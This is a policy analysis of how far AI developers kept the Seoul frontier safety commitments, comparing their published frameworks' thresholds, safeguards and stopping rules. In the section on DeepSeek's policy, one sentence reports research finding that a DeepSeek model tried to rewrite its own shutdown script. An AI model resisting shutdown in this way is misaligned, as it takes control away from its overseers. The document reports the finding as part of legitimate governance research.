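The Midas Project went further than METR by checking whether each of the sixteen companies had publicly fulfilled every component of the commitment. It interpreted the commitment as a promise to adopt, by 10 February 2025, "red line" policies for testing whether a model's risks have become unacceptable. It gave each company a letter grade in its Seoul Commitment Tracker.

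Ten of the sixteen companies failed at least one component, and six received an F. Anthropic had the best grade, a B-. The Midas Project also found every company's risk thresholds vague and incomplete, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft, though it credited several companies with addressing biological weapons, cybersecurity and the risks of autonomous models.

METR lists ten of the original signatories as having published a framework, while the Midas Project lists ten as having fallen short. The two results are compatible because only six companies passed every component of the Midas Project's review, so at least four of the ten on METR's list must have failed one. Meta and xAI are among them. The Midas Project names both alongside Mistral in its announcement, which makes three quite different cases look alike. Mistral had published nothing, xAI had a draft, and Meta had a framework in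 which METR found both thresholds and conditions for halting development.

METR's list also omits six of the original signatories. The Midas Project's six Fs may well have gone to the four companies that had published nothing and to IBM and Samsung. If so, the same six companies failed completely in both reviews. The reviews differ in how much credit they give for a published document. The Midas Project's test is closer to what the companies signed, but it requires more judgement because the Seoul text has so many qualifications. METR's list is easier for others to reproduce.

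### How the total depends on the rule

The table below uses the documents that METR listed or mentioned in March 2025, except for the last row, which gives the Midas Project's result from 19 February.

| What counts as keeping the promise | Original sixteen | All twenty signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing any document in response, including IBM's and Samsung's | 12 | 14 |
| Publishing a framework on METR's list, including xAI's draft | 10 | 12 |
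| Publishing a finished framework | 9 | 11 |
| Publishing a finished framework with capability thresholds | 7 | 8 |
| Publishing a finished framework for the first time after Seoul | 6 | 8 |
| Fulfilling every component, according to the Midas Project | 6 | Not graded |

The row on thresholds comes closest to the stricter reading of the Seoul text, under which a framework must contain what the numbered paragraphs describe. It excludes Naver and Cohere because METR found no capability thresholds in their documents. So nine is the best count of companies that published a finished framework, and seven is a better count of those that published the kind they had promised. The row on first publication excludes the three companies that already had frameworks when they signed.

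The totals for twenty companies need more caution because the row on first publication includes Magic, which wrote its policy after the Seoul summit but before it had promised anything.

### The four companies that joined on 7 February

The regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported on 7 February, three days before the summit began, that the British government had added Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI to the list of signatories. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train AI models. Magic is a Californian company that hopes to reach artificial general intelligence by automating research and coding. MiniMax and 01.AI are Chinese developers of language models, and their addition raised the number of Chinese signatories from one to three.

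| Signatory added | Document | First published | Status in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | July 2024 | Listed by METR, with no update |
| Nvidia | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | By March 2025 | Listed by METR, with no update |
| MiniMax | None | – | None |
| 01.AI | None | – | None |

Magic had met the main requirement seven months before it signed, so it gained a place on the list for work it had already done. Nvidia's document was public by March, but it isn't clear whether it was out in time for the summit. Unlike most developers, Nvidia sorts risks by a model's capabilities, intended use and autonomy. METR found no capability thresholds in the document.

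It would be unfair to criticise MiniMax and 01.AI for having nothing ready after three days, when the original companies had almost nine months. But the two Chinese companies chose to sign a text whose deadline fell the following week, and the British government chose to add them without announcing a later deadline. Ten months afterwards, METR still listed both companies as having published nothing. Including all four newcomers barely changes the share of companies that had published, from about 63% (10 of the original 16 on METR's list) to 60% (12 of 20).

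### The count since Paris

In the December 2025 edition of its comparison, METR still counted the same twelve companies as in March. xAI had replaced its draft with a final version, but no company that had missed the deadline altogether had since published a framework. Those companies do not seem to have been just a few months late.

Researchers have since reported different numbers of signatories that failed to publish a framework, mostly because they treat IBM and Samsung differently. Stelling and colleagues name six: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, count eight of twenty, which fits METR's list if IBM and Samsung are also counted as failures. They note that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, but that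 the problem was not specific to China.

Chinese developers did make promises elsewhere. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) describes voluntary commitments that 17 of them had recently signed in China, including one to define "realistic safety risk baselines". Zhang and colleagues date these commitments to December 2024. They add that in July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a model framework for other developers to adopt. It has "yellow lines" that give early warning and "red lines" that mark unacceptable risk. This gave any Chinese signatory that wanted to write its own framework a detailed local example.

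Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework two years after signing the Seoul commitments, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index grades nine leading developers on safety, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. It also reports no published framework for Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, neither of which signed the commitments.

The Future of Life Institute also told Mistral to publish a full safety framework, and ranked the company last of the nine. Mistral could conceivably have a framework that outsiders have not seen. Stelling and colleagues explain that companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. But companies promised at Seoul to publish their frameworks, so supplying one only to a regulator would not keep that promise.

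Some companies kept revising their frameworks after publishing them. By December 2025, METR had recorded updates from four of the twelve companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. The Future of Life Institute also lists Meta among the companies with fuller frameworks by June 2026. Anthropic has revised its framework most often. In November 2026, METR's index listed nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from that year. Anthropic also published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025.

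## Whether the published frameworks contained what was promised

Most companies with a framework at the time of the Paris summit had set thresholds, described safeguards and included some kind of stopping rule. Far fewer had set thresholds that an outsider could check, promised firmly to stop, or arranged for anyone outside the company to verify compliance. Anthropic and OpenAI came closest to meeting the Seoul commitments. Among the signatories with a finished framework, Cohere and Naver fell furthest short.

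The best guide to the documents of the time is the comparison of twelve frameworks that METR published in March 2025. METR looked for nine elements it had first identified in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and most of them correspond to a paragraph of the Seoul commitments:

| Element | Seoul paragraph | Frameworks with it, out of 12 | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|---|
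| When or how often to test models | I | 9 | Cohere, Meta, Nvidia |
| Tests that bring out a model's full abilities | I | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| Capability thresholds | II | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Security for weights | III | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards against misuse | III | 11 | Cohere |
| Conditions for halting deployment | IV | 8 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | IV | 7 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
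| Accountability | VI and VIII | 10 | Nvidia, xAI |
| Plans to update the framework | V | 12 | None |

METR recorded whether a framework contained an element but didn't rate the element's strength, and some of its classifications are debatable. Its December 2025 edition credited Nvidia with conditions for halting development and Cohere with safeguards against misuse, although it listed no new version of either company's document. Any of these counts could therefore be off by one or two.

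Stelling and colleagues scored the same twelve companies in much more detail. They used framework versions published after the Paris summit for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, so only the other eight companies' scores are direct evidence of what was published by the summit deadline.

### Risk assessment (paragraph I)

The companies had promised to assess risks throughout a model's life, and nine of the twelve gave some indication of when they would. OpenAI planned to test whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled. Anthropic would consider a full assessment after a fourfold increase, or after six months of improvements such as fine-tuning. Naver aimed to test every three months, or sooner if performance rose sixfold. xAI wrote only that it intended to test future models before public release.

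G42 would presume that its model was below a threshold if it did worse on public tests than another company's model that was definitely below that threshold. This shortcut is sensible for a company that trails the leaders, but it makes G42's assessment no more reliable than the testing of the other model.

### Thresholds (paragraph II)

The lack of capability thresholds at Cohere, Naver and Nvidia isn't automatically a breach, because the Seoul text lets companies use estimates of risk instead. Stelling and colleagues describe both Cohere and Nvidia as rating harms by likelihood and severity. But a rating scale serves as a threshold only if the company sets the rating at which it must act.

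The other nine varied a great deal. xAI's draft named a virology test, a hacking test and a test of honesty, but gave the thresholds as "X%", with example figures such as 15% on the virology test. xAI planned to choose the real tests and numbers later. METR counted this as having thresholds, but xAI had only shown what one might look like. Magic promised to introduce full testing for dangerous capabilities once its models scored above 50% on a public coding test. Anyone could check that figure, but it marks when testing starts rather than when risk becomes intolerable.

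Most companies described their thresholds in words. Microsoft sorted models into low, medium, high and critical risk, and said it had chosen qualitative thresholds because they were flexible. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) includes one of the few numbers, in a threshold for models that substantially speed up AI progress, for example to twice its 2020–2024 rate. Stelling and colleagues scored eight of the twelve companies at 10% or less on numerical thresholds. They found that many relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift", meaning extra help to an attacker, without saying how much help is meaningful. Two competent testers could therefore disagree about whether the same results put a model over the threshold.

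The companies had also promised to explain how they chose their thresholds and to take advice from trusted actors. Stelling and colleagues found that no company documented a process for deciding how much risk to accept. They gave nearly all of the companies 0% for seeking outside guidance on that decision, though a company can record whom it consulted without any new science.

### Safeguards (paragraph III)

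Nearly every company described how it would protect its weights and prevent misuse, but the level of detail varied widely. Amazon named its encryption standards and required staff to use hardware security tokens. xAI stated in one sentence that it intended to stop "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing its model, Grok. Naver's framework did not address the security of weights.

The companies were vaguer about how well their safeguards had to work. They listed refusals, filters and monitoring, but Stelling and colleagues found no company that set a measurable standard, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass a safeguard. Without such a standard, outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards bring a model back below its threshold, which was their purpose in the Seoul text.

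### Stopping (paragraph IV)

Six of the sixteen original signatories had conditions for halting both development and deployment, so at most six had covered the whole of the pause commitment. Amazon and Naver covered only deployment. The table summarises the wording that METR quotes from these eight companies:

| Company | What it would do if safeguards fell short |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | Pause development and deployment until it could deal with the risk |
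| G42 | Restrict deployment if safeguards against misuse were too weak, and pause development if security was too weak |
| OpenAI | Deploy only models rated "medium" or lower after safeguards, and develop further only those rated "high" or lower |
| Anthropic | Use interim measures or, failing those, withdraw the model or delete its weights; pause the training of equally capable models until security was adequate |
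| Meta | Stop development at its critical threshold, and withhold release at its high one |
| Google DeepMind | Follow a response plan that "may involve" putting deployment or development on hold |
| Amazon | Withhold the model from deployment until it had adequate safeguards |
| Naver | Deploy only if safeguards had proved effective |

Microsoft's promise is the plainest, although Microsoft itself decides whether it has dealt with the risk sufficiently. Google DeepMind's is the weakest of the six that cover both stages, because a plan that "may involve" a pause also permits continuing. Google DeepMind did make one firm promise, which was to release a model for general use only after a governance body had approved the case for its safety. This promise doesn't cover internal use or releases to restricted groups.

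Stelling and colleagues were stricter. Their highest score for stopping rules was 50%, which they gave to Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Every other company got 25% or less. By then xAI had written that it "may" temporarily shut a system down. That seems to deserve no more credit than Microsoft's promise that it "will pause", so their ranking on this point is not very convincing.

### Investment, responsibility and openness (paragraphs V to VII)

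It is almost impossible to tell from a framework whether a company has kept its promise to continue investing in safety, and none of METR's nine elements concerns spending. All twelve companies said they would update their frameworks, and some said how often they would review them. Microsoft planned to discuss improvements every six months, and Amazon planned to revisit its framework at least once a year.

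On responsibility, G42 set up a governance board of four officers, identified by job title. Anthropic had a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties included making sure the policy had sufficient resources, which is nearly the wording of paragraph VI. Cohere's chief executive delegated the final decision on releases to its chief scientist. Meta referred only to "a leadership team". Release decisions were a relative strength across the industry, with ten of the twelve companies in the study by Stelling and colleagues scoring at least 50%. But seven did not say who would check those decisions, and scored 0% for internal audit.

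Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon promised to publish information about their tests. For details too sensitive to publish, Anthropic and G42 made promises that fit the Seoul text's provision on home governments. Anthropic promised to notify the US government if a model needed a higher standard of protection than Anthropic then applied, and G42 promised to give the government of the United Arab Emirates more detailed information. Google DeepMind "aimed" to inform "appropriate" authorities, which it did not name.

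### The role of outsiders (paragraph VIII)

Companies had promised to explain what part outsiders play in assessing a model's risks, judging whether the framework is adequate, and checking that the company follows it.

Most companies mentioned assessing models, though often with conditions. Google DeepMind "may use" external evaluators, and Meta would involve outside experts "where appropriate". OpenAI went further and promised that independent auditors would check its test results, but its own advisory group or leadership would decide how often. xAI's draft promised that outside teams would test its safeguards.

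Few companies addressed the other two tasks. G42 promised a yearly external review of whether its framework was adequate and, according to Stelling and colleagues, yearly external audits of its compliance. Anthropic promised an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but this would cover only whether it had followed its procedures, not whether the results were good. METR quotes no comparable promise on compliance from the other companies.

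METR also quotes no company as saying that no outsider would check its compliance, although such a statement would have satisfied paragraph VIII. It would have been easy to write but embarrassing, which may be why companies left the subject out.

G42 had little reputation for safety before Seoul and little to fear from the laws expected at the time. The recognition explanation predicted that such a company would make a serious effort and, judging by its published framework, G42 did. But SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues did their study, had helped G42 write the framework. Stelling and colleagues also point out that a company far from the frontier may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because it faces less pressure to carry them out.

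### Meta's framework against paragraphs II to IV

Meta's framework is a useful test case because it is neither the best nor the worst, and because Meta explicitly states that it follows from the Seoul commitments. In version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework, Meta (2025) sorts models into three levels. It will release a "moderate" model, withhold a "high" one, and stop developing a "critical" one if it cannot reduce the risk.

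| Promise at Seoul | What Meta wrote | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| II: Set thresholds | Three levels, each with consequences | Yes |
| II: Explain the choice | Starts from catastrophic outcomes and gives four criteria for including them | Yes |
| II: Give examples of intolerable situations | Eight attack scenarios, covering cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons | Yes |
| II: Take advice from trusted actors | Mentions outside experts and governments, without naming any | Partly |
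| II: Make it possible to assess a breach | Sets no fixed measures, and senior staff make the final assessment | Barely |
| III: Explain how it will choose and apply safeguards | Describes a process and lists examples such as filtering and staged release | Partly |
| III: Secure unreleased weights | Limits who has access, with an exception for cost at the critical level | Partly |
| IV: Set out a process for models that reach a threshold | Gives four steps to follow at the critical level | Yes |
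| IV: Stop if the risk stays too high | Promises to stop, but may reclassify the model | Mostly |

The main problem with the thresholds is the word "uniquely". A model is critical only if it "would uniquely enable" one of the attack scenarios. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* objects that it is unclear how to interpret this. Meta defines the word in an appendix to mean that the scenario "would not occur without this particular model", but the definition makes the problem worse. Suppose Meta and a rival each have a model that would let a small group make a biological weapon. Meta's model is not critical, because the group could use the rival's instead. If the rival had the same rule, its model wouldn't be critical either.

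Such a model doesn't clearly belong at the high level, because Meta defines that level as giving attackers significant help without enabling any of the scenarios. It might even count as moderate, in which case Meta could release it. Meta measures extra help against what people can do with existing resources, including existing AI models, so a second dangerous model adds little to the first.

Meta's rule has a reasonable basis, since withholding a model does little good if everyone already has an equivalent. But the companies had promised at Seoul to say when risk becomes intolerable, and under this rule the answer depends partly on whether someone else has already been reckless. Meta also left out loss of human control, one of the two severe risks that ministers singled out at Seoul.

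On security, Meta wrote that it would protect a critical model from theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". The first condition is fair, but the second means that Meta could leave its most dangerous model less well protected because better protection would cost too much. Oddly, Meta attached no such condition to models at the high level, which are less dangerous. The Seoul text calls for "robust" security controls and makes no exception for cost.

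Meta's stopping rule is better. If a model appears to reach the critical level, Meta will pause development, reduce the risk as far as it can, and investigate whether anything else would still prevent the catastrophe. The pause continues unless Meta finds such an obstacle, in which case it adds the obstacle to its framework as a new scenario and can reclassify the model from critical to high. The reasoning is sound, because making a weapon takes many steps and help with one of them may not be enough. But the companies had promised to act on thresholds defined in advance, and Meta allows itself to change a threshold after a model has crossed it. The damage is limited, since Meta can resume developing a model at the high level but still cannot release it.

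### Google's condition about other developers

Google DeepMind attached a condition to its whole February 2025 framework. It argued that some safeguards do much less good unless every relevant developer applies them, so its own adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the company's post announcing the framework, calls security a "collective-action problem".

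To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose five developers have equally dangerous models and a thief needs only one. Each developer has a 50% chance of losing its model with weak security and a 10% chance with strong security, independently of the others. If all five have weak security, the thief succeeds about 97% of the time. If Google alone pays for strong security, the thief's chance falls only to 94%, but if all five do, it falls to 41%.

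But the argument fails if Google reaches a threshold first. When nobody else has such a model, strong security cuts the thief's chance from 50% to 10%, whatever other companies do. A leading developer is likely to be the first to cross a new threshold. The argument is also weak for models that escape human control, because one company's uncontrolled model is still dangerous when another company has one too.

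Whether a conditional promise satisfies paragraph IV depends on which part of the paragraph it addresses. The companies first agreed to set out the processes they "intend to follow", and a company can honestly intend to follow a process only under certain conditions. But their promise to stop in extreme cases had no condition about competitors. The Seoul text allows thresholds to reflect any relevant risk factor, so a company could take competitors into account when defining its threshold, as Meta did. Making the protocols themselves optional, however, falls short of the commitment.

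Google also didn't specify which organisations had to act, what counted as similar, or who would judge. Four of the original signatories had published nothing when the Paris summit opened, so Google could arguably have treated its condition as unmet from the start. Having sixteen companies sign the same text at a summit was meant partly to reassure each one about its rivals, but Google evidently wanted more reassurance than signatures could give.

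Google was not the only company to take its competitors into account. Stelling and colleagues found clauses in later versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks that let the companies judge their safeguards partly by what competitors do. They warn that if every company measures itself against the others, one company's lower standard can lead the rest to lower theirs.

### SaferAI's scores

The SaferAI study is the most detailed assessment of the frameworks, and the scores look very poor. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, G42 at 24% and Meta at 21%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve frameworks would still have scored only 54%.

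Stelling and colleagues used 65 weighted criteria, grouped into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. They scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment) and marked down phrases such as "may consider". At least two researchers reviewed the initial scores for consistency.

Several gaps lowered nearly every company's score. No company scored above 10% for looking for kinds of risk not yet identified, and none reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%. Most companies also lost marks in governance because they had no senior risk officer, risk committee or internal audit.

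But Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and these ask for much more than the companies promised at Seoul. The companies never agreed to search for unknown risks, to express acceptable risk as a probability multiplied by a severity, or to appoint a chief risk officer. Anthropic's 34% therefore doesn't mean that it kept a third of its promises. The criteria closest to the Seoul text give a fairer picture:

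| Seoul paragraph | Closest criterion | Highest score | Low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | Thresholds described in words | 50% (Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI) | Google DeepMind, 25% |
| III | Security measures | 74% (Amazon) | Naver and xAI, 0% |
| III | Safeguards against misuse | 40% (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI) | 10% |
| IV | Stopping when safeguards fall short | 50% (Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI) | The other eight, 25% or less |
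| VI | Rules for deciding on release | 75% (six companies) | Cohere and xAI, 10% |
| VIII | External audit | 90% (G42) | Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, 10% |

The best companies score considerably higher on this narrower test, but no company scores above 50% on thresholds or stopping rules, which are the core of the agreement. Google DeepMind and xAI would probably have scored slightly higher in February 2025, because Stelling and colleagues found that both had since weakened some of their wording.

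The scores also measure what the documents contain rather than how safe the companies are. A company could set its thresholds far too high and still score well for having them, while one with excellent private practices but a short framework would score badly. This helps explain why Stelling and colleagues put Meta just above Google DeepMind, while other ratings that consider research and published test results put Meta well below.

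### Whether the science was too immature

The companies' best defence is that nobody yet knew how to do what critics wanted. Three days before the Paris summit, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published its *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), which called setting thresholds challenging given the "nascent understanding of AI risk". Its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), published that May, explained that most developers had settled on capability thresholds for biological risks as a compromise, because capabilities are easier to measure than risk and a better guide to it than the computing power used in training.

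Governments had much the same difficulty. According to the UK government, they left Seoul still needing to develop their own proposals. The companies had also reserved the right to change their approaches. It would be unreasonable to expect, nine months after the summit, a precise figure for the risk of an AI-assisted pandemic, so the scarcity of numerical thresholds is forgivable.

The defence doesn't cover everything that was missing, though. The right to change approaches doesn't excuse a company from having thresholds or a stopping rule. Many of the gaps also had nothing to do with science. Google DeepMind wrote "may" where it could have written "will", as Microsoft did. Meta could have left out "commercially practicable". It could also have avoided "uniquely", since its later *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* uses the test of whether a model would "substantially contribute" to an attack.

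SaferAI's scores provide a rough test of the defence. If immature science were the main problem, companies should have done much better on governance, where they could copy banks and nuclear operators, than on risk analysis, where many methods don't yet exist. The best practices do show that difference, with a combined score of 75% for governance and 39% for risk analysis. But the median company did almost as badly on governance (20%) as on risk analysis (17%).

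## Whether the companies would have published without the summits

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published safety frameworks before the Seoul summit, so they would have had them without it. The summits probably determined when most of the later companies published, and a few might not have published at all without them.

No one can observe what the companies would have done without the summits, so the evidence is indirect. If the summits had an effect, companies should have published at times that fit the summit calendar, signatories should have published more often than similar companies that did not sign, and some companies should name the commitments as their reason. But a new law or a jump in what models can do may coincide with a summit, and companies that sign may differ from those that don't. A company that would have published anyway also gains by announcing that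 it has kept a promise.

### Frameworks before Seoul

The idea for these policies came from outside government. Zhang and colleagues recount that Anthropic developed its Responsible Scaling Policy with METR and published it in September 2023. METR made a more general proposal for such policies later that month. The promises that seven companies had made to the White House in July did not include such policies.

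Anthropic can hardly have written such a detailed policy in reply to the British request for safety policies, which went out only weeks before, in the month the policy was published. But the timing doesn't entirely rule out the summit's influence, because Anthropic's chief executive had known since May that Britain was planning one.

OpenAI followed with its own policy in December 2023, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Both were already preparing their policies when they answered the British request in October 2023, so the Bletchley summit did not give them the idea. The summit may have hurried them, since each had publicly revealed that its policy was unfinished, but Anthropic's example could have had the same effect. Google DeepMind published in the month of the Seoul summit, perhaps because it wanted a framework before signing, but that summit would have changed the date by a few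 months at most.

### The rush before Paris

The pace at which companies published their first frameworks changed sharply in early 2025. The table counts the twelve companies on METR's list:

| Period | Length | First frameworks | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to the Seoul summit | 8 months | 3 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Seoul summit to December 2024 | 7 months | 2 | Magic, Naver |
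| January to March 2025 | 3 months | 7 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, xAI (draft) |
| April to December 2025 | 9 months | 0 | None |

Up to the end of 2024, about one company every three months published its first framework. At that pace, four more would have done so in 2025. Seven did, all by the end of March. By this crude estimate, about three of the seven would not have published that year without the Paris deadline, and about four published sooner because of it.

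The numbers are too small to support much confidence in that split, and the pace might have risen anyway as the idea spread. But if the idea was spreading by itself, it is odd that the spread stopped in March 2025. Most large Western developers had a framework by then, so there were fewer left to publish one, but IBM, Inflection and Mistral had none and didn't publish one in the rest of the year.

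A request alone was evidently not enough to get Amazon, Meta and Microsoft to publish. The British request of September 2023 set no date for a finished policy, and none of the three answered it with a document that METR counts as a framework. About fifteen months later, after promising to publish by a fixed date, all three did. The deadline was not the only difference, since their models had improved in the meantime and European rules were closer.

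xAI's draft, with its "X%" thresholds, is better evidence for the deadline than any finished framework, because a company has little reason to release a document in that state unless a date is approaching.

The main rival explanation is European law. Just before the Paris summit, Matteo Pistillo of the research organisation Apollo Research noted in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* that the second draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already called for companies to adopt a safety and security framework. A company preparing for the code would already have had much of the work under way. But the draft called for companies to make the framework available to the EU's AI Office, not to the public, and the duties on general-purpose models began only in August 2025. European law can therefore explain why Meta or Amazon was writing a framework that winter, but not why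 they published in February, before the summit. We would expect that timing if the companies wanted official recognition.

### The reasons companies gave

Meta wrote in its framework that the document followed from the Seoul commitments, and METR describes the documents from IBM and Samsung as responses to the same commitments. Stelling and colleagues introduce all twelve frameworks as having followed the Seoul summit, but the three oldest first appeared before it. Magic published its policy seven months before it signed the commitments.

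Even a clear statement like Meta's shows only that Seoul was a reason the company was happy to give in public. A company gets credit for saying it published to keep a promise, but not for saying it published because a law was coming. Statements of intention are even weaker evidence. Inflection, for example, promised to discuss its framework in France and did not. Internal plans from before the Seoul summit would be much better evidence, particularly those from Amazon, Meta and Microsoft.

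### Companies that did not sign

A fair comparison requires similar companies that did not sign, but there are few because nearly every leading Western developer signed. The best-known exceptions are Chinese, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. Those two had not published a framework by June 2026, but neither had two of the signatories, Zhipu and Mistral. That summer the Future of Life Institute gave failing safety grades to DeepSeek and to two signatories, xAI and Mistral.

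Magic's policy of July 2024 shows that a company could publish one without having promised a government anything. But sixteen companies, most of them much larger, had promised to publish theirs two months earlier, and Magic may have been following them. If the summit made frameworks look normal, it also influenced companies that never signed, so comparing them with signatories would understate its effect.

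### The Chinese commitments of December 2024

Alibaba and DeepSeek had also joined fifteen other Chinese developers, including Baidu and ByteDance, in signing a set of AI Safety Commitments in December 2024 under the state-backed China AI Industry Alliance. Zhang and colleagues quote promises to assess a model's safety before release and to keep testing it throughout its life, which are close to paragraph I of the Seoul text. The promise to set risk baselines loosely resembles Seoul's thresholds. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out the similarity a few weeks before the Paris summit.

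The resemblance suggests that the Seoul text, or the frameworks behind it, influenced Chinese developers. However, the promises that Zhang and colleagues quote do not include publishing a framework, and the companies disclosed little. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise, which found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek had reportedly tested its models for hacking and self-replication without disclosing the results. In July 2025 the Chinese commitments gained five more signatories and a promise to strengthen the assessment of misuse in "frontier fields".

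Seoul's deadline probably did not make the difference, because Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed the text with the deadline and did not publish either. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of China's main AI conference, suggests a likelier reason, which is that leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of compliance. If so, they would wait for their own regulators, whatever they had signed abroad.

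### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

DeepSeek did eventually publish, still without having signed at Seoul. On 3 December 2026 it released a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes three tiers, which depend on how a new model compares with those of other developers:

| Tier | Capability in the area of risk | Condition for releasing the weights |
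|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Pass the standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the frontier | Analyse red lines, add mitigations and get approval from a new ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to frontier models | Show a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the red lines, keep written records and get the committee's approval |

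If DeepSeek judges the risk unacceptable, it will not release the model. The policy therefore has the main parts of a safety framework, at least for release.

DeepSeek seems to have drawn on sources other than the Seoul text. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company refers to red lines from the second version of the model framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its four areas of risk are cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. These are almost the same four that Zhang and colleagues list from the EU's code of practice, and "systemic risk" is also the EU's term.

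DeepSeek also faced pressure at home. In September 2026 the Chinese standards body National Technical Committee 260 had issued official guidance, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), whose preface raises the worry that self-improving AI could advance beyond what humans can foresee and control. About a week before DeepSeek published, Concordia AI reported that one of DeepSeek's models had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script, at a rate of 40% without the provider's safeguards and 12% with them. DeepSeek is unlikely to have written the whole policy in a week, so this finding could have affected little more than the publication date.

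According to *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, DeepSeek said it published its policy because models had become far more capable and more and more research pointed to systemic risks. The Seoul summit may have contributed indirectly by helping to make such documents normal. But DeepSeek had not signed the commitments and published two and a half years after the summit, which suggests that strong models and domestic expectations can be enough to lead a company to publish.

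Zhipu, by contrast, had signed the commitments but still had no published framework in June 2026. Yet in August it delayed the open release of GLM-5.3 on safety grounds. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay.

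### Promises to the White House

A study of earlier promises shows how easily one can attribute a company's behavior to signing when it is due to the kind of company that signs. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Jennifer Wang and three colleagues examines the sixteen companies that had made eight voluntary commitments to the US government. Seven signed in July 2023, eight in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024.

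Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, using the original wording. One indicator was whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company scored 1 if public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator, and 0 otherwise. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

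The average score was about 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Wang and colleagues gave a zero when they found no public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have had security measures, and may have had good reasons to keep them private. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, but this was partly because those that made neither got the points automatically.

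The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other companies 41%. These two comparisons divide the companies in nearly the same way, because the Forum's six members were the first seven signatories except Inflection. Inflection signed as early as the others but scored 37%, below the September group's average.

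The study does not establish that signing early, or signing at all, improved what companies did. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better, since both groups had had more than 15 months to act. Their search also covered practices from the beginning of 2023, so a company could earn a point for something it did that spring, before anyone signed in July. Every company in the study had signed, so there was no unsigned company for comparison. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories of future commitments report publicly after, say, six months, partly to show what they did differently because of their promise, which the governments at Seoul did not ask companies to do.

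Ten of the sixteen companies on the White House list also signed the Seoul commitments, counting Nvidia, which joined in 2025. Eight of these ten are on METR's list of companies with frameworks, while none of the other six (Adobe, Apple, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI) is. This difference may overstate the effect of signing, because most of those six were not trying to build the most advanced general-purpose models and so had much less reason to write a framework, whether or not anyone asked them to sign.

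A comparison among signatories is more informative. Nine of the original Seoul signatories had also made the White House commitments:

| Companies | White House score | Framework by about the time of the Paris summit |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | 67–83% | Finished, with capability thresholds |
| IBM | 53% | Summary of existing practices |
| Cohere | 43% | Finished, without capability thresholds |
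| Inflection | 37% | None |

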